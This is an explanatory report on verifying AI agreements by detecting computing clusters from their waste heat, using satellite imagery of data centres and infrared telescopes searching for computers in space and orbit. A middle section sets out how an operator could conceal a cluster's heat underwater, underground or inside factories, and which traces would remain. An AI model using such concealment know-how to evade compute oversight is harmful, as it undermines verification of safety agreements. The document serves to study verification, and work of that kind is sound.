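Hot roofs helped reveal Portsmouth, but an AI data center may not have them. Liquid carries most of the heat from its chips to chillers or cooling towers outdoors, so the main roof can be pale and no warmer than a warehouse's. A modern AI rack is slightly more than two meters tall and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in other data centers. Blowing air out through the walls would not remove enough heat. According to Epoch AI, the chillers and cooling towers have to be outside because they release hot air or water vapor, and a building with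 rows of giant chillers next to it has a good chance of being a data center.

Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, because a site that runs steadily must be able to remove all the heat it produces. Epoch AI does this with satellite photographs. Koopmanschap and Barten put the capacity of an air-cooled chiller at a few hundred tons, where a "ton" of cooling removes about 3.5 kilowatts of heat. A hundred chillers of 300 tons each could remove about 105 MW. The site may use considerably less, since operators install spare chillers and may not have filled every hall with servers, so Epoch AI also checks permits and company documents.

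The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains what to look for at sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Most of the useful features are visible in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters. Cooling towers stand in clusters with large round fans on top. Air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers, with smaller fans that are visible only in even sharper images. Backup generators form regular rows of thin rectangles without fans. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. These patterns vary, and some data centers have their water-cooled chillers or electrical substations indoors.

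Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a data center, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images can't show the chips but thinks the images are good enough for broad estimates of capacity. It also found that company announcements about the two sites it studied, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, Tennessee, did not always match what the images showed.

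A photograph can show that a data center has chillers, and a sharp thermal image might also show whether they are running. In December 2025 the British company SatVu released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter resolution (SatVu 2025). SatVu said the image showed which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active. This is plausible because each pixel covers about one-eight-hundredth the area of a Landsat-8 thermal pixel, so it averages the heat of a piece of equipment with less of its surroundings. But SatVu sells such images, and its announcement included no temperatures and no comparison with the mine's electricity records.

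SatVu also described the activity as "near-real-time", but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, reported that the image most likely dated from 2023, before the company's HotSat-1 satellite failed that December. SatVu did not name the mine, but Riot Platforms has one in Rockdale that draws 700 MW, so the demonstration may be of little use for judging whether satellites could detect a site a tenth or a hundredth of that size.

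The planned replacement, HotSat-2, uses wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometers, according to Teague and colleagues. These shorter wavelengths give a sharper picture with the same mirror, but by day the picture mixes reflected sunlight with the heat. An analyst could still see which of two identical chillers side by side was hotter, but accurate temperatures are harder to get. Satellites that measure sea temperature, for example, compare two channels near 11 and 12 micrometers to correct for water vapor in the air, and their instruments have much coarser resolution.

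### Do data centers warm the land around them?

If a data center warmed the land for kilometers around, a verifier could search whole countries with coarse thermal images that already exist. Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues reported warming on this scale in *The data heat island effect*, a preprint from March 2026. They selected 8,472 sites outside dense urban areas from a database of more than 11,000 data center locations, so that other city heat would not distort the result. They used surface temperatures from NASA's MODIS instruments for 2004 to 2024, on a 500-meter grid. After correcting for the seasons and removing outliers, they compared the temperature at each site once it opened with the average for the previous five years.

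The land was 2.07 °C warmer on average after a data center opened, and individual sites warmed by 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The average warming was still 1 °C 4.5 kilometers away and faded out at about 10 kilometers. Marinoni and colleagues estimated that more than 340 million people lived within the affected areas. They compared the effect with the urban heat island, the extra warmth of cities, which they put at 4 to 6 °C.

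The comparison measures each place against its own past, not against similar land without a data center, so it does not isolate the heat of the computers. Uptime Institute, an industry research organization, notes that the analysis implicitly attributes the warming to waste heat from cooling systems. But builders also replace plants and soil with roofs and asphalt, which changes the surface temperature even if the building stays empty.

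Some details of the results are hard to explain with either cause. The average hardly changed when Marinoni and colleagues compared the sites with the previous 12 months (2.03 °C) or the previous ten years (2.12 °C), and they treat this consistency as support. But a large site takes around two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so at many sites the builders would already have cleared the land before the 12-month period began. Server heat should increase gradually as the operator fills the halls, but Marinoni and colleagues found a sudden step in the month of opening. No site became cooler, which is also odd because ordinary weather variation should have made some cooler than their five-year average. The step may come partly from the way Marinoni and colleagues processed the data.

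The larger problem is the amount of energy. A circle with a radius of 10 kilometers has an area of 314 square kilometers, so a gigawatt of heat spread evenly over it comes to

10⁹ W / (3.14 × 10⁸ m²) ≈ 3.2 W/m²

The midday sun delivers up to about 1,000 watts per square meter. If the land reflects one percentage point less of that light, it absorbs another 10 watts per square meter, about three times the 3.2 watts that the gigawatt provides. According to Zhang and von Hippel, a surface near 300 K radiates about 6 more watts per square meter for each degree it warms. The gigawatt could therefore warm the surface by about half a degree at most, and by less once moving air carries heat away.

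Most of the sites in the preprint must have been far smaller than a gigawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that only 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide drew more than 10 MW. Pilz and Heim thought this was probably an undercount, but it still suggests that most of the 8,472 sites drew less than 10 MW. If all the land within 4.5 kilometers of a site is at least 1 °C warmer, it radiates about 380 MW more. A 10 MW data center could supply less than 3% of that.

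In November 2026, Jiawei Jing published a study in *Environmental Research Letters* that reached the opposite conclusion from Marinoni and colleagues. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, summarizes it. Jing compared 13 years of thermal images of 12 data centers near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025, with control sites, and separated daytime from nighttime images. By day, the ground was 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler once a data center was operating, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the cropland or open fields it had replaced.

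The night images are a better test of waste heat because there is no sunlight to affect the measurement. At night, the temperature change directly over the buildings was negligible, and the ground across the whole cluster, which is several kilometers wide, warmed by less than 0.3 °C. Jing also looked at sites in dry and continental climates. Nights there did become warmer, but the warming began during construction, before any servers were running, and ordinary developments such as warehouses showed the same pattern. He calculated that warming on the scale of the earlier claim would take 6 to 43 times as much heat as the data centers could release.

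Jing is probably right that server heat does not warm whole districts by 2 °C, because the energy argument does not depend on his sample and the simple calculation above supports the same conclusion. However, he works for the Makuhari Development Corporation, and 12 sites in one region can't disprove a global average. HeadTopics' *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate*, a politically slanted summary, reports that his strongest analysis relies on a single facility whose construction and operating periods were clearly separate, and that he attributed most of the cluster's slight night warming to built surfaces releasing the day's heat.

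Heat is much easier to see when it is concentrated. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers about 3.5 square kilometers and should draw about 1.2 GW once complete, or roughly 340 watts per square meter of land. Most of this power will leave as heat through cooling equipment that occupies only part of the site. Harper reports that in dry climates, concentrated exhaust vents can warm the air within a few hundred meters by less than 1 °C. A verifier should therefore look for hot equipment in sharp images, preferably taken at night. A coarse map of daytime warming would flag new warehouses and might show a data center with a pale roof on former farmland as a cool spot.

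### How small a site a verifier could find

Researchers studying AI agreements have counted on satellites for some time, usually without stating how small a site they expect to find. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six include satellite surveillance. One of the earlier proposals, *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024), combines satellite surveillance with aircraft, power monitoring and whistleblower protection. Of the eight, only Scher and Thiergart's proposal includes seismic and other geophysical sensors, which can help confirm a suspected underground site but need to be close to it. None of the eight assesses how well these methods work as the forbidden cluster gets smaller.

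Koopmanschap and Barten made that assessment themselves. The table gives their findings for sites whose operators make no effort to hide them.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Heat | Typical cooling equipment | Prospects for recognition from orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | Good |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly good, since few buildings of this size have such equipment |
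| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Poor, since hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Practically none |

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks too big for its building. The computers fit into about 2,000 square meters, but only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Smaller data centers don't have this mismatch. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling units look like those on 43% of US commercial buildings.

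The evidence for a detection limit near 10 MW is weak and comes mainly from a classifier for satellite images that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort or better images might reveal smaller sites.

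If a country has five million commercial buildings and a classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand, analysts have to investigate 5,000 false alarms to find perhaps one hidden project. Electricity records could shorten the list, because most businesses use less power at night, while a training cluster runs around the clock. But so do smelters, paper mills, chip factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 with a combined capacity of about 10 GW. Utilities would also have to share their records, and a government running the hidden project could prevent that.

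Whether a 10 MW detection limit is good enough depends on what the agreement forbids. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit clusters that can perform more than 10¹⁹ operations a second, and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets the limit at 10²⁰. These limits correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips running at their peak 16-bit speed, so a satellite would have a fair chance of finding an undisguised violation. Both proposals would also require licenses for clusters a hundred times smaller, most of which would be very hard to recognize from orbit.

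The draft treaty mentioned earlier is much stricter. It would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which together give off only 16 to 24 kilowatts of heat, and would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of peak speed, 100 H100s could finish a run of that size in about 290 days. Their 100 kilowatts of heat would look like an ordinary building's. Waste heat can therefore help enforce a ban on the largest training runs, but enforcing the draft treaty's limits would have to depend almost entirely on chip records, inspections and informants.

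All these estimates become less favorable to detection if the operator is trying to hide the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They add that nobody has studied deliberate concealment in much depth.

### When an operator hides the heat

A data center can't avoid producing heat, but its operator can release that heat where it is harder to detect or interpret, most obviously in water. Satellites have tracked warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant releases about 5,900 MW into the sea from a single point at the surface. Teague and colleagues examined a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed and concluded that its heat would usually mix with so much water that the surface temperature would change by less than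 the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Thermal images would probably reveal the cluster only in very shallow or calm water, and clouds would often block the view.

The water would hide most of an underwater cluster's heat, but the project would leave other signs. Few shipyards can make large pressure-resistant hulls. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and fewer can handle the heavy power cables that such a cluster would need. Satellites can track the yards and the ships. Repairs would also attract attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. The operator of an underwater cluster would need frequent repair visits or a lot of spare equipment.

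The underwater cluster in the study would draw 150 to 200 MW, and nobody has operated anything close to that size under water. Microsoft's best-known test module drew 240 kilowatts, and an offshore facility near Shanghai, which is only partly submerged, was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026. Teague and colleagues think a state could build such a cluster if it accepted large costs and delays, but would probably choose another way to hide its computing. They worry most that a state could finish building before anyone was looking, because satellites couldn't then observe the construction.

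Underground sites are easier to maintain, and a satellite can't see computers and cooling equipment that are entirely below the surface, but the heat still has to come out. A temperature difference of 50 °C across 50 meters of typical rock conducts only about 3 watts per square meter, so removing 100 MW this way would take more than 30 square kilometers of rock surface. The rock can absorb some heat at first, as an asteroid might for a machine in space, but a large site that runs for months needs an outlet for warm air or water.

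On land, an outlet that releases tens of megawatts of heat is a small, hot target for a high-resolution thermal camera, but a large river can hide the heat. Three underground Soviet reactors near Krasnoyarsk released up to 6 GW into the Yenisei, and Zhang and von Hippel calculated that ASTER might have missed even this much heat if the warm water had mixed perfectly with the river. A verifier could still look for excavation, deliveries and the power supply.

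Teague and colleagues consider an ordinary industrial building even easier to use as cover. A satellite can still see the heat, but it doesn't stand out because factories are expected to be hot. The verifier has to determine whether the factory's products explain its energy use. A plant that uses 130 MW more than its production requires would be suspicious, but inspectors could only discover this if they can see its electricity records and check what it makes.

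An operator could avoid the electricity grid by generating power on site, but a gas-fired plant with an efficiency of 40% would release another 195 MW of waste heat to supply a 130 MW data center. Large gas turbines also need fuel and have exhaust stacks, which the Federation of American Scientists lists among the features visible from above.

Chip records work regardless of where a data center releases its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that once inspectors track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden sites mainly at the start of an agreement. That search could still be large. Researchers have not traced 4.5 million existing chips to a particular company. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners elsewhere. Even when a verifier knows who owns a chip, its location may be unknown. Epoch AI's public catalog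 covers only the largest and most visible sites, and it gives the locations of only about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips.

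## Detecting a gigawatt computer elsewhere in the solar system

A computer in deep space can't hide its heat in a river or among factories, and it radiates against a very cold sky. A telescope pointed at the right place could detect a gigawatt of waste heat across most of the solar system. But the Sun warms an enormous number of rocks, many of which give off as much heat, so a verifier would have to distinguish the computer from them.

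### How bright a gigawatt looks

The flux density of a radiator follows from Planck's law, which gives the brightness of a blackbody at temperature T and frequency ν:

B(ν, T) = (2hν³/c²) / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

Here h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. A blackbody source that radiates a total power P equally in all directions has, at distance d, a flux density of

F = (P / 4πd²) × (πB(ν, T) / σT⁴)

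The term P/4πd² is the total flux across all wavelengths, and πB/σT⁴ is the fraction of that flux per hertz. For a 300 K radiator observed at 10 micrometers, that fraction is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hertz. One gigawatt at 1 AU therefore gives the 0.008 Jy mentioned earlier, or about 8 millijanskys (mJy). Fluxes from farther out are more usefully given in microjanskys (µJy), or millionths of a jansky.

| Distance from the telescope | Flux density of 1 GW at 10 micrometers |
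|---|---|
| 1 AU | 8.1 mJy |
| 5 AU, about as far as Jupiter | 0.32 mJy |
| 30 AU, about as far as Neptune | 8.9 µJy |
| 100 AU | 0.81 µJy |

These figures assume that the operator does not try to hide the computer. A flat two-sided panel would look twice as bright as assumed here when seen face-on and very faint when seen edge-on. A colder radiator would also be fainter at 10 micrometers.

### How far infrared telescopes could see it

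NASA's WISE telescope, launched in December 2009, photographed the entire sky in six months. *The Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE)* (Wright, Eisenhardt and colleagues, 2010) reports that the telescope could detect sources of 1 mJy at 12 micrometers. A computer giving off a gigawatt of heat 1 AU from the telescope would appear at about 10 mJy at that wavelength, so WISE could have seen it out to about 3.2 AU. The detectors for 12 micrometers and longer needed frozen hydrogen to cool them, and it ran out later in 2010, so the WISE maps at these wavelengths can't show anything built since.

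Its successor for this purpose will be NEO Surveyor, a 50-centimeter telescope that NASA is building to find asteroids that could hit the Earth. NASA plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027 (NASA 2026). It will observe from a point between the Earth and the Sun, about 1.5 million kilometers from the Earth. *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues 2023) gives its required sensitivity as 110 to 280 µJy at wavelengths of 6 to 10 micrometers. The limit varies because sunlit dust between the planets glows in the infrared, and there is more of it in some directions than others.

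MIRI, the mid-infrared camera on the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), detects point sources about 50 times fainter than the earlier Spitzer telescope could, according to *The Science Performance of JWST as Characterized in Commissioning* (2022). Astronomers don't all define sensitivity the same way. In *The Mid-Infrared Instrument for the James Webb Space Telescope, IX*, for example, Glasse, Rieke and colleagues (2015) predicted the faintest source MIRI could measure with a signal ten times the noise after 10,000 seconds. For a moving object in the solar system, a limit measured on moving objects is better.

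In *JWST sighting of decameter main-belt asteroids and view on meteorite sources*, Burdanov, de Wit and colleagues (2025) searched 93.5 hours of MIRI images that other astronomers had taken at 15 micrometers to study the planets of the star TRAPPIST-1. The star lies close to the plane in which most asteroids orbit. A faint asteroid is invisible in a single exposure, and adding many exposures together smears it into a streak. Burdanov and colleagues therefore used a computer to try a wide range of speeds and directions, shifting the images to match each one before adding them together. When the speed and direction matched an asteroid's motion, its light added up in one spot.

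The search found eight known asteroids and 139 unknown ones, roughly 10 to 500 meters wide. To measure how many it had missed, the researchers added artificial moving objects to the images and ran the search again. It found all the artificial objects of 1.5 µJy or brighter and half of those at 0.5 µJy. A gigawatt computer 1 AU from the telescope would have a flux density of 12 mJy at 15 micrometers, so the same method would reliably detect it out to 90 AU and have an even chance of detecting it at about 160 AU.

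The table applies the same calculation to each telescope. The distances assume a 300 K radiator.

| Telescope and band | Detection limit | 1 GW at 1 AU in this band | Greatest distance for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISE, 22 micrometers | 6 mJy | 12 mJy | 1.4 AU |
| WISE, 12 micrometers | 1 mJy | 10 mJy | 3.2 AU |
| NEO Surveyor, 4 to 5.2 micrometers | 0.065 to 0.12 mJy | 0.3 mJy | 1.6 to 2.1 AU |
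| NEO Surveyor, 6 to 10 micrometers | 0.11 to 0.28 mJy | 4.7 mJy | 4.1 to 6.5 AU |
| JWST, 15 micrometers | 0.0005 to 0.0015 mJy | 12 mJy | 90 to 160 AU |

### Checking one place or searching everywhere

JWST's long detection range helps only a verifier who already knows where to look, perhaps because they tracked a launch. The usable part of a full MIRI image in these programs was 72 by 113 arcseconds, and the sky contains about 5 × 10¹¹ square arcseconds, so covering it would take some 61 million images. Burdanov and colleagues' data came from 11 visits to the star that averaged 8.5 hours each. At 8.5 hours per image, searching the entire sky would take about 60,000 years. Searching only within 10 degrees of the plane of the planets would still take 10,000 years, and the computer could meanwhile move from an unsearched area into a searched one.

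A verifier could also search JWST images taken for other purposes. Burdanov and colleagues expect thousands of small asteroids to appear in these images in the coming years. But the images would cover only a random sample of tiny patches of the sky, so a hidden project could easily never appear in one.

NEO Surveyor is less sensitive than MIRI but covers much more sky. Each image covers about 12 square degrees, some 19,000 times the usable MIRI field, and each observation takes only 180 seconds. The telescope will repeatedly survey the sky between 45 and 120 degrees from the Sun, up to 40 degrees on either side of the Earth's orbital plane. A computer on a steeply tilted orbit could spend long periods outside this band, but it would have to cross the plane twice per orbit. Over its five-year survey, NEO Surveyor would have a good chance of recording an unconcealed gigawatt computer anywhere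 from the Earth's neighborhood to the asteroid belt, though it is less certain that anyone would recognize it as a computer.

### The same heat as an asteroid

An asteroid gives off as much heat as it absorbs from the Sun. Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square meter at 1 AU and 218 at 2.5 AU, in the middle of the asteroid belt. A dark asteroid there absorbs a gigawatt if it is about 2.4 kilometers wide, with a cross-section of 4.6 square kilometers. An astronomer who measures only the total heat cannot distinguish this asteroid from a 1 GW computer.

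The eight known asteroids in JWST's images were 200 to 2,500 meters wide and had flux densities of 100 to 1,700 µJy. A gigawatt radiator 2.5 AU from the telescope would have a flux density of about 1,950 µJy at 15 micrometers, slightly more than the brightest of them.

Smaller machines would be even less conspicuous. The 139 unknown asteroids had flux densities of 0.5 to 600 µJy. At a distance of 2 AU, a 300 K machine would need only 160 kW to match the faintest and about 200 MW to match the brightest. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example, at 130 MW, would fall within this range. Burdanov and colleagues had no reason to test for machines, and their measurements could not have ruled one out. They had only one infrared band, and each object stayed in view for between 30 minutes and 8 hours, too briefly to establish its orbit. They estimated each object's distance by comparing its motion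 with that of known asteroids, then calculated its size by assuming that sunlight heated it. The best evidence that these objects are rocks is that their sizes, taken together, match what collisions between asteroids should produce.

There are very many possible lookalikes. WISE measured the heat of more than 150,000 asteroids in 2010, according to *Validation of the Survey Simulator tool for the NEO Surveyor mission* (2023). Mainzer and colleagues expect NEO Surveyor to discover 200,000 to 300,000 more near Earth's orbit.

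### Solar power and nuclear power

A solar-powered computer is especially hard to distinguish from a rock by its total heat, because both emit only the energy they absorb from the Sun. If its panels convert 30% of the sunlight that hits them into electricity, they must intercept 3.3 GW to supply 1 GW. That requires about 2.4 square kilometers of panels at 1 AU, or 15 square kilometers at 2.5 AU. The panels radiate roughly 2.3 GW as heat, and the computer's radiators emit the other gigawatt. At 2.5 AU, a dark asteroid 4.4 kilometers wide would emit the same total.

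At 30 AU, the panels would need an area of 2,200 square kilometers, so an operator would almost certainly use a nuclear reactor instead, which would make the heat harder to explain. The next table shows how quickly the anomaly grows with distance by comparing a dark sphere heated only by the Sun with a nuclear-powered sphere that has a 300 K surface and releases 1 GW of its own heat.

| Distance from the Sun | Average temperature of a dark, sunlit sphere | Width of a dark asteroid with 1 GW of heat | Computer's heat compared with the sunlight it could absorb |
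|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 278 K | 1.0 km | 1.4 times |
| 2.5 AU | 176 K | 2.4 km | 8 times |
| 5 AU | 124 K | 4.8 km | 34 times |
| 30 AU | 51 K | 29 km | 1,200 times |
| 100 AU | 28 K | 97 km | 13,500 times |

The last column understates the difference for most real designs. A reactor that turns 30% of its heat into electricity produces 3.3 GW of heat to supply a 1 GW computer, and all of it has to leave the machine.

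A verifier has to know an object's size to tell whether it emits more energy than it absorbs. Infrared surveys usually calculate size from heat by assuming that the object is a sunlit rock, so the verifier needs a size measurement that doesn't depend on this assumption.

### Temperature and color

The most useful additional measurement is temperature. Burdanov and colleagues use a standard model in which the hottest point on an asteroid, where the Sun is directly overhead, has a temperature given by

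T⁴ = (1 − A)S / (εησr²)

S is the sunlight at 1 AU, r is the distance from the Sun in AU, A is the share of sunlight the surface reflects, and ε is the surface's emissivity. The factor η corrects for roughness, rotation and other properties of the surface. For a dark rock with η = 1, the formula gives about 400 K at 1 AU, 250 K at 2.5 AU and 180 K at 5 AU.

Asteroids vary, so a verifier can't treat every slightly warm one as suspicious. Average values of η range from 0.77 for some distant groups to 1.4 for near-Earth asteroids, which changes the calculated temperature by about 16%. Even so, ordinary rock beyond about 2 AU should not reach 300 K anywhere on its surface. A 300 K source at 5 AU would therefore be clearly anomalous, but 300 K is normal near the Earth's orbit, where solar panels work best.

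Astronomers measure the temperature by comparing brightness in two bands. Figures from Wright and colleagues imply that if a blackbody cools from 283 K to 200 K, its light at 4.6 micrometers fades about 15 times as much as its light at 12 micrometers. NEO Surveyor will use its two bands to measure the temperatures of nearby asteroids in this way. But a 300 K radiator gives off little light between 4 and 5.2 micrometers, so NEO Surveyor would detect a gigawatt computer in that band only out to 1.6 to 2.1 AU. Beyond that distance, which is about where the computer's temperature becomes unnatural, it would see the computer only in the other band and could set only an upper limit on its temperature.

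JWST could then measure the object at several wavelengths, if it were given telescope time. At 30 AU, natural bodies average about 50 K and shine most strongly near 57 micrometers. A gigawatt radiator at 300 K at that distance would give about 14 µJy at 15 micrometers, well above JWST's limit.

A solar-powered computer at 2.5 AU would probably show a mixture of temperatures, with its large panels at about 190 K, close to an asteroid's temperature, and its radiators at 300 K. Asteroids also vary in temperature, being hottest where the Sun is overhead and colder toward the edges, but no part of an ordinary asteroid at 2.5 AU would reach 300 K.

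### Reflected light, spectra and movement

Visible light gives a separate check on an asteroid's size. A small, bright asteroid can reflect as much sunlight as a large, dark one, so estimates from visible light alone can be wrong by a factor of three or four. Infrared measurements near the peak wavelength usually give the size to within 10 to 20%, according to Burdanov and colleagues. Combining the visible and infrared measurements shows what fraction of sunlight the surface reflects, normally between 3 and 40%.

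The nuclear-powered sphere at 2.5 AU has a cross-section of 0.54 square kilometers, about an eighth that of the asteroid that emits the same heat. If the sphere reflects 5% of the sunlight that hits it, an astronomer who took it for an asteroid would calculate that it reflects only 0.6%, which is much darker than any normal asteroid. If its operator painted it white so that it reflected 80%, the astronomer would calculate 10%, which is normal for an asteroid. White paint would not disguise the sphere at 5 AU, where it would appear to reflect only about 2%.

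This test doesn't detect a solar-powered computer, because its panels are as large as an asteroid that would emit the same heat. But the panels are flat and shiny, so they might produce bright flashes as they turn.

Such checks would need other telescopes. NEO Surveyor should report each discovery within three days, according to *Visual-band brightnesses of Near Earth Objects that will be discovered* (2024), but spectra have to come from telescopes that mostly observe in visible or near-infrared light. A spectrum could show whether a surface is made of rock, because silicate minerals have broad features around 10 micrometers that a painted metal panel would lack. Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, suggest looking in reflected light for the reddening that long exposure to space may cause in metal. They proposed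 this for old alien probes, and the surfaces of a recently built computer might not have had time to redden.

Sunlight also pushes on whatever it hits. At 2.5 AU the pressure is only 7 × 10⁻⁷ newtons per square meter, but a computer made mostly of thin panels has little mass for its area. If the computer has 5 kilograms of mass per square meter of sunlit surface, sunlight would push it about 500 kilometers off its expected path in a month. Seen from 2 AU away, that shift is 0.3 arcseconds, slightly less than the position error that NEO Surveyor's requirements allow. After a year, the shift would be tens of arcseconds and easy to measure. The rock with the same heat output has roughly 3 million kilograms behind each square meter, so sunlight hardly moves it.

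Astronomers would still need a long series of observations, because a steady outward push looks much like slightly weaker gravity from the Sun. Gas escaping from a comet can also push it off course. A compact nuclear-powered machine with heavy shielding would move much more like a rock, as would a computer attached to an asteroid.

Changes in brightness can help too, but asteroids also vary as they rotate. 2001 YP90, a known asteroid in the JWST images, varied between 550 and 1,300 µJy over three hours because it is elongated. Observations over several years might reveal a nuclear-powered computer. If its orbit took it from 2 to 3 AU from the Sun, the heat it generated would stay the same, while an asteroid on the same orbit would absorb and emit less than half as much heat at 3 AU as at 2 AU. A sudden rise in heat, such as from an operator switching on a reactor, would also be hard to explain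 naturally.

### Looking for objects that make their own light

Loeb and Turner (2011), in *Detection Technique for Artificially-Illuminated Objects in the Outer Solar System and Beyond*, based a search for alien cities on the same difference between sunlight and an internal source of power. They were interested in the Kuiper belt, a region of icy bodies mainly between 30 and 50 AU from the Sun. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance on its way to one of these bodies, and the reflected light weakens by about the same factor again on its way back. Lamps on the surface lose brightness only on the way to Earth. Far from the Sun, where the two distances are nearly equal,

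reflected sunlight ∝ 1/D⁴, while artificial light ∝ 1/D²

If an object moves from 30 to 33 AU from the Sun, its reflected sunlight fades by about 32%, but light from its own lamps fades by only 17%. Astronomers can tell which kind of light they are seeing by tracking the object's brightness for years.

Loeb and Turner calculated that existing telescopes could detect a city as bright as Tokyo at the edge of the solar system. At 30 AU, an 8-meter telescope would need an exposure of about 500 seconds. Earth's night side, with lighting that uses around 2 × 10¹² watts, would be visible from about 1,000 AU.

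A search for artificial light would miss a hidden computer that kept its lights off, since a computer needs no lighting and a 300 K radiator gives off practically no visible light. Loeb and Turner point out that a search could also fail because the inhabitants had put their lights underground or wanted to stay hidden. Comparing measurements at different distances would still work for heat, because the total heat received from a natural body also falls with the fourth power of distance, while the heat from a nuclear-powered computer falls with the square.

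This has been difficult to test. Eldadi and Loeb (2026), in *A Framework for Applying the Loeb–Turner α-Slope Test to Archival Photometry*, applied the visible-light version of the test to 913 bodies beyond Neptune, using brightness measurements from many observatories. They analyzed each combination of object, observatory and color filter separately. Of the 186 combinations that passed their quality checks, 53 matched reflected sunlight, 24 matched an object making its own light and 109 matched neither.

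Pluto shines by reflected sunlight, but none of its 22 combinations clearly showed the expected fourth-power rule. In the only one that passed every check, brightness changed with roughly the 5.5th power of distance. When Eldadi and Loeb analyzed all 22 together and allowed for differences between instruments, they obtained a power of 3.95 ± 0.18, consistent with the expected 4.

Eldadi and Loeb attribute the 24 apparently self-luminous results to calibration errors, mainly because all of them came from the two Pan-STARRS telescopes in Hawaii. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Pan-STARRS supplied 170 of the 186 results that passed, so all 24 would come from it by chance about one time in ten. The failure with Pluto is stronger evidence of calibration errors, as is the fact that five objects appeared to reflect sunlight in some combinations and to make their own light in others.

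Distance also changes slowly that far from the Sun. The triple object Lempo moved only from 30.59 to 31.09 AU during the Pan-STARRS observations. Over that range the two rules differ by about 3% in brightness, which is similar to the measurement errors. Eldadi and Loeb expect the ten-year survey by the Vera C. Rubin Observatory to show which rule each of hundreds of objects follows. In their simulation of Rubin's observations of Pluto, the data gave the correct exponent to within 0.05, although the simulation left out brightness changes from rotation.

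An infrared version would be harder, because no planned survey in the table above could detect a gigawatt at 30 AU. The verifier would need repeated JWST observations of the same object, and by then would already suspect it because of its temperature.

### Computers in Earth orbit

The machines discussed so far are all hypothetical, but companies are preparing to put large numbers of AI computers in Earth orbit. On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission approved Starmind, SpaceX's planned network of a million satellites. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes satellites 70 to 75 meters across at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometers. Each would have solar panels that generate up to 250 kilowatts and a 110-square-meter array of two-sided radiators kept edge-on to the Sun.

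The radiators look small for that much power. If 110 square meters is the area of one side, they would have to run at about 100 °C to shed 250 kilowatts from both sides. At 60 °C, the highest temperature Forethought gives for coolant leaving current chips, they would shed about 150 kilowatts. Either the satellites will usually run well below their peak power, or SpaceX intends to run the radiators hotter than current chips allow.

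Nobody has yet built anything on this scale. The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre* reports that the startup Starcloud ran an advanced AI chip on a satellite in late 2025, and that Google did the same in October 2026 through its Suncatcher project. Elon Musk has promised a first launch of SpaceX's Starmind satellites in the last quarter of 2027. Mathur's *Data centres in space* reports that SpaceX must have 100,000 of them in orbit by November 2035 and half a million by November 2038. The company's existing network has just over 11,000 satellites. Amazon's competing satellite business has suggested that launching the full million could take centuries.

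These computers would be easy to see. From 1,000 kilometers away, a satellite radiating 250 kilowatts at 300 K would have a flux density of about 45,000 Jy at 10 micrometers, 45 million times that of the faintest source WISE could detect at 12 micrometers. When the satellite passed 500 kilometers overhead, even a 1-meter telescope on the ground could distinguish details of about 6 meters at 10 micrometers, enough to separate the main parts of a 70-meter structure. Visible light would give a sharper picture.

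A verifier could estimate the computer's maximum power from the size of its solar panels. At 30% efficiency, generating 250 kilowatts requires about 610 square meters of panels in full sunlight. If a satellite continuously gave off more heat than its panels and body could absorb, it must have another source of power, such as a reactor.

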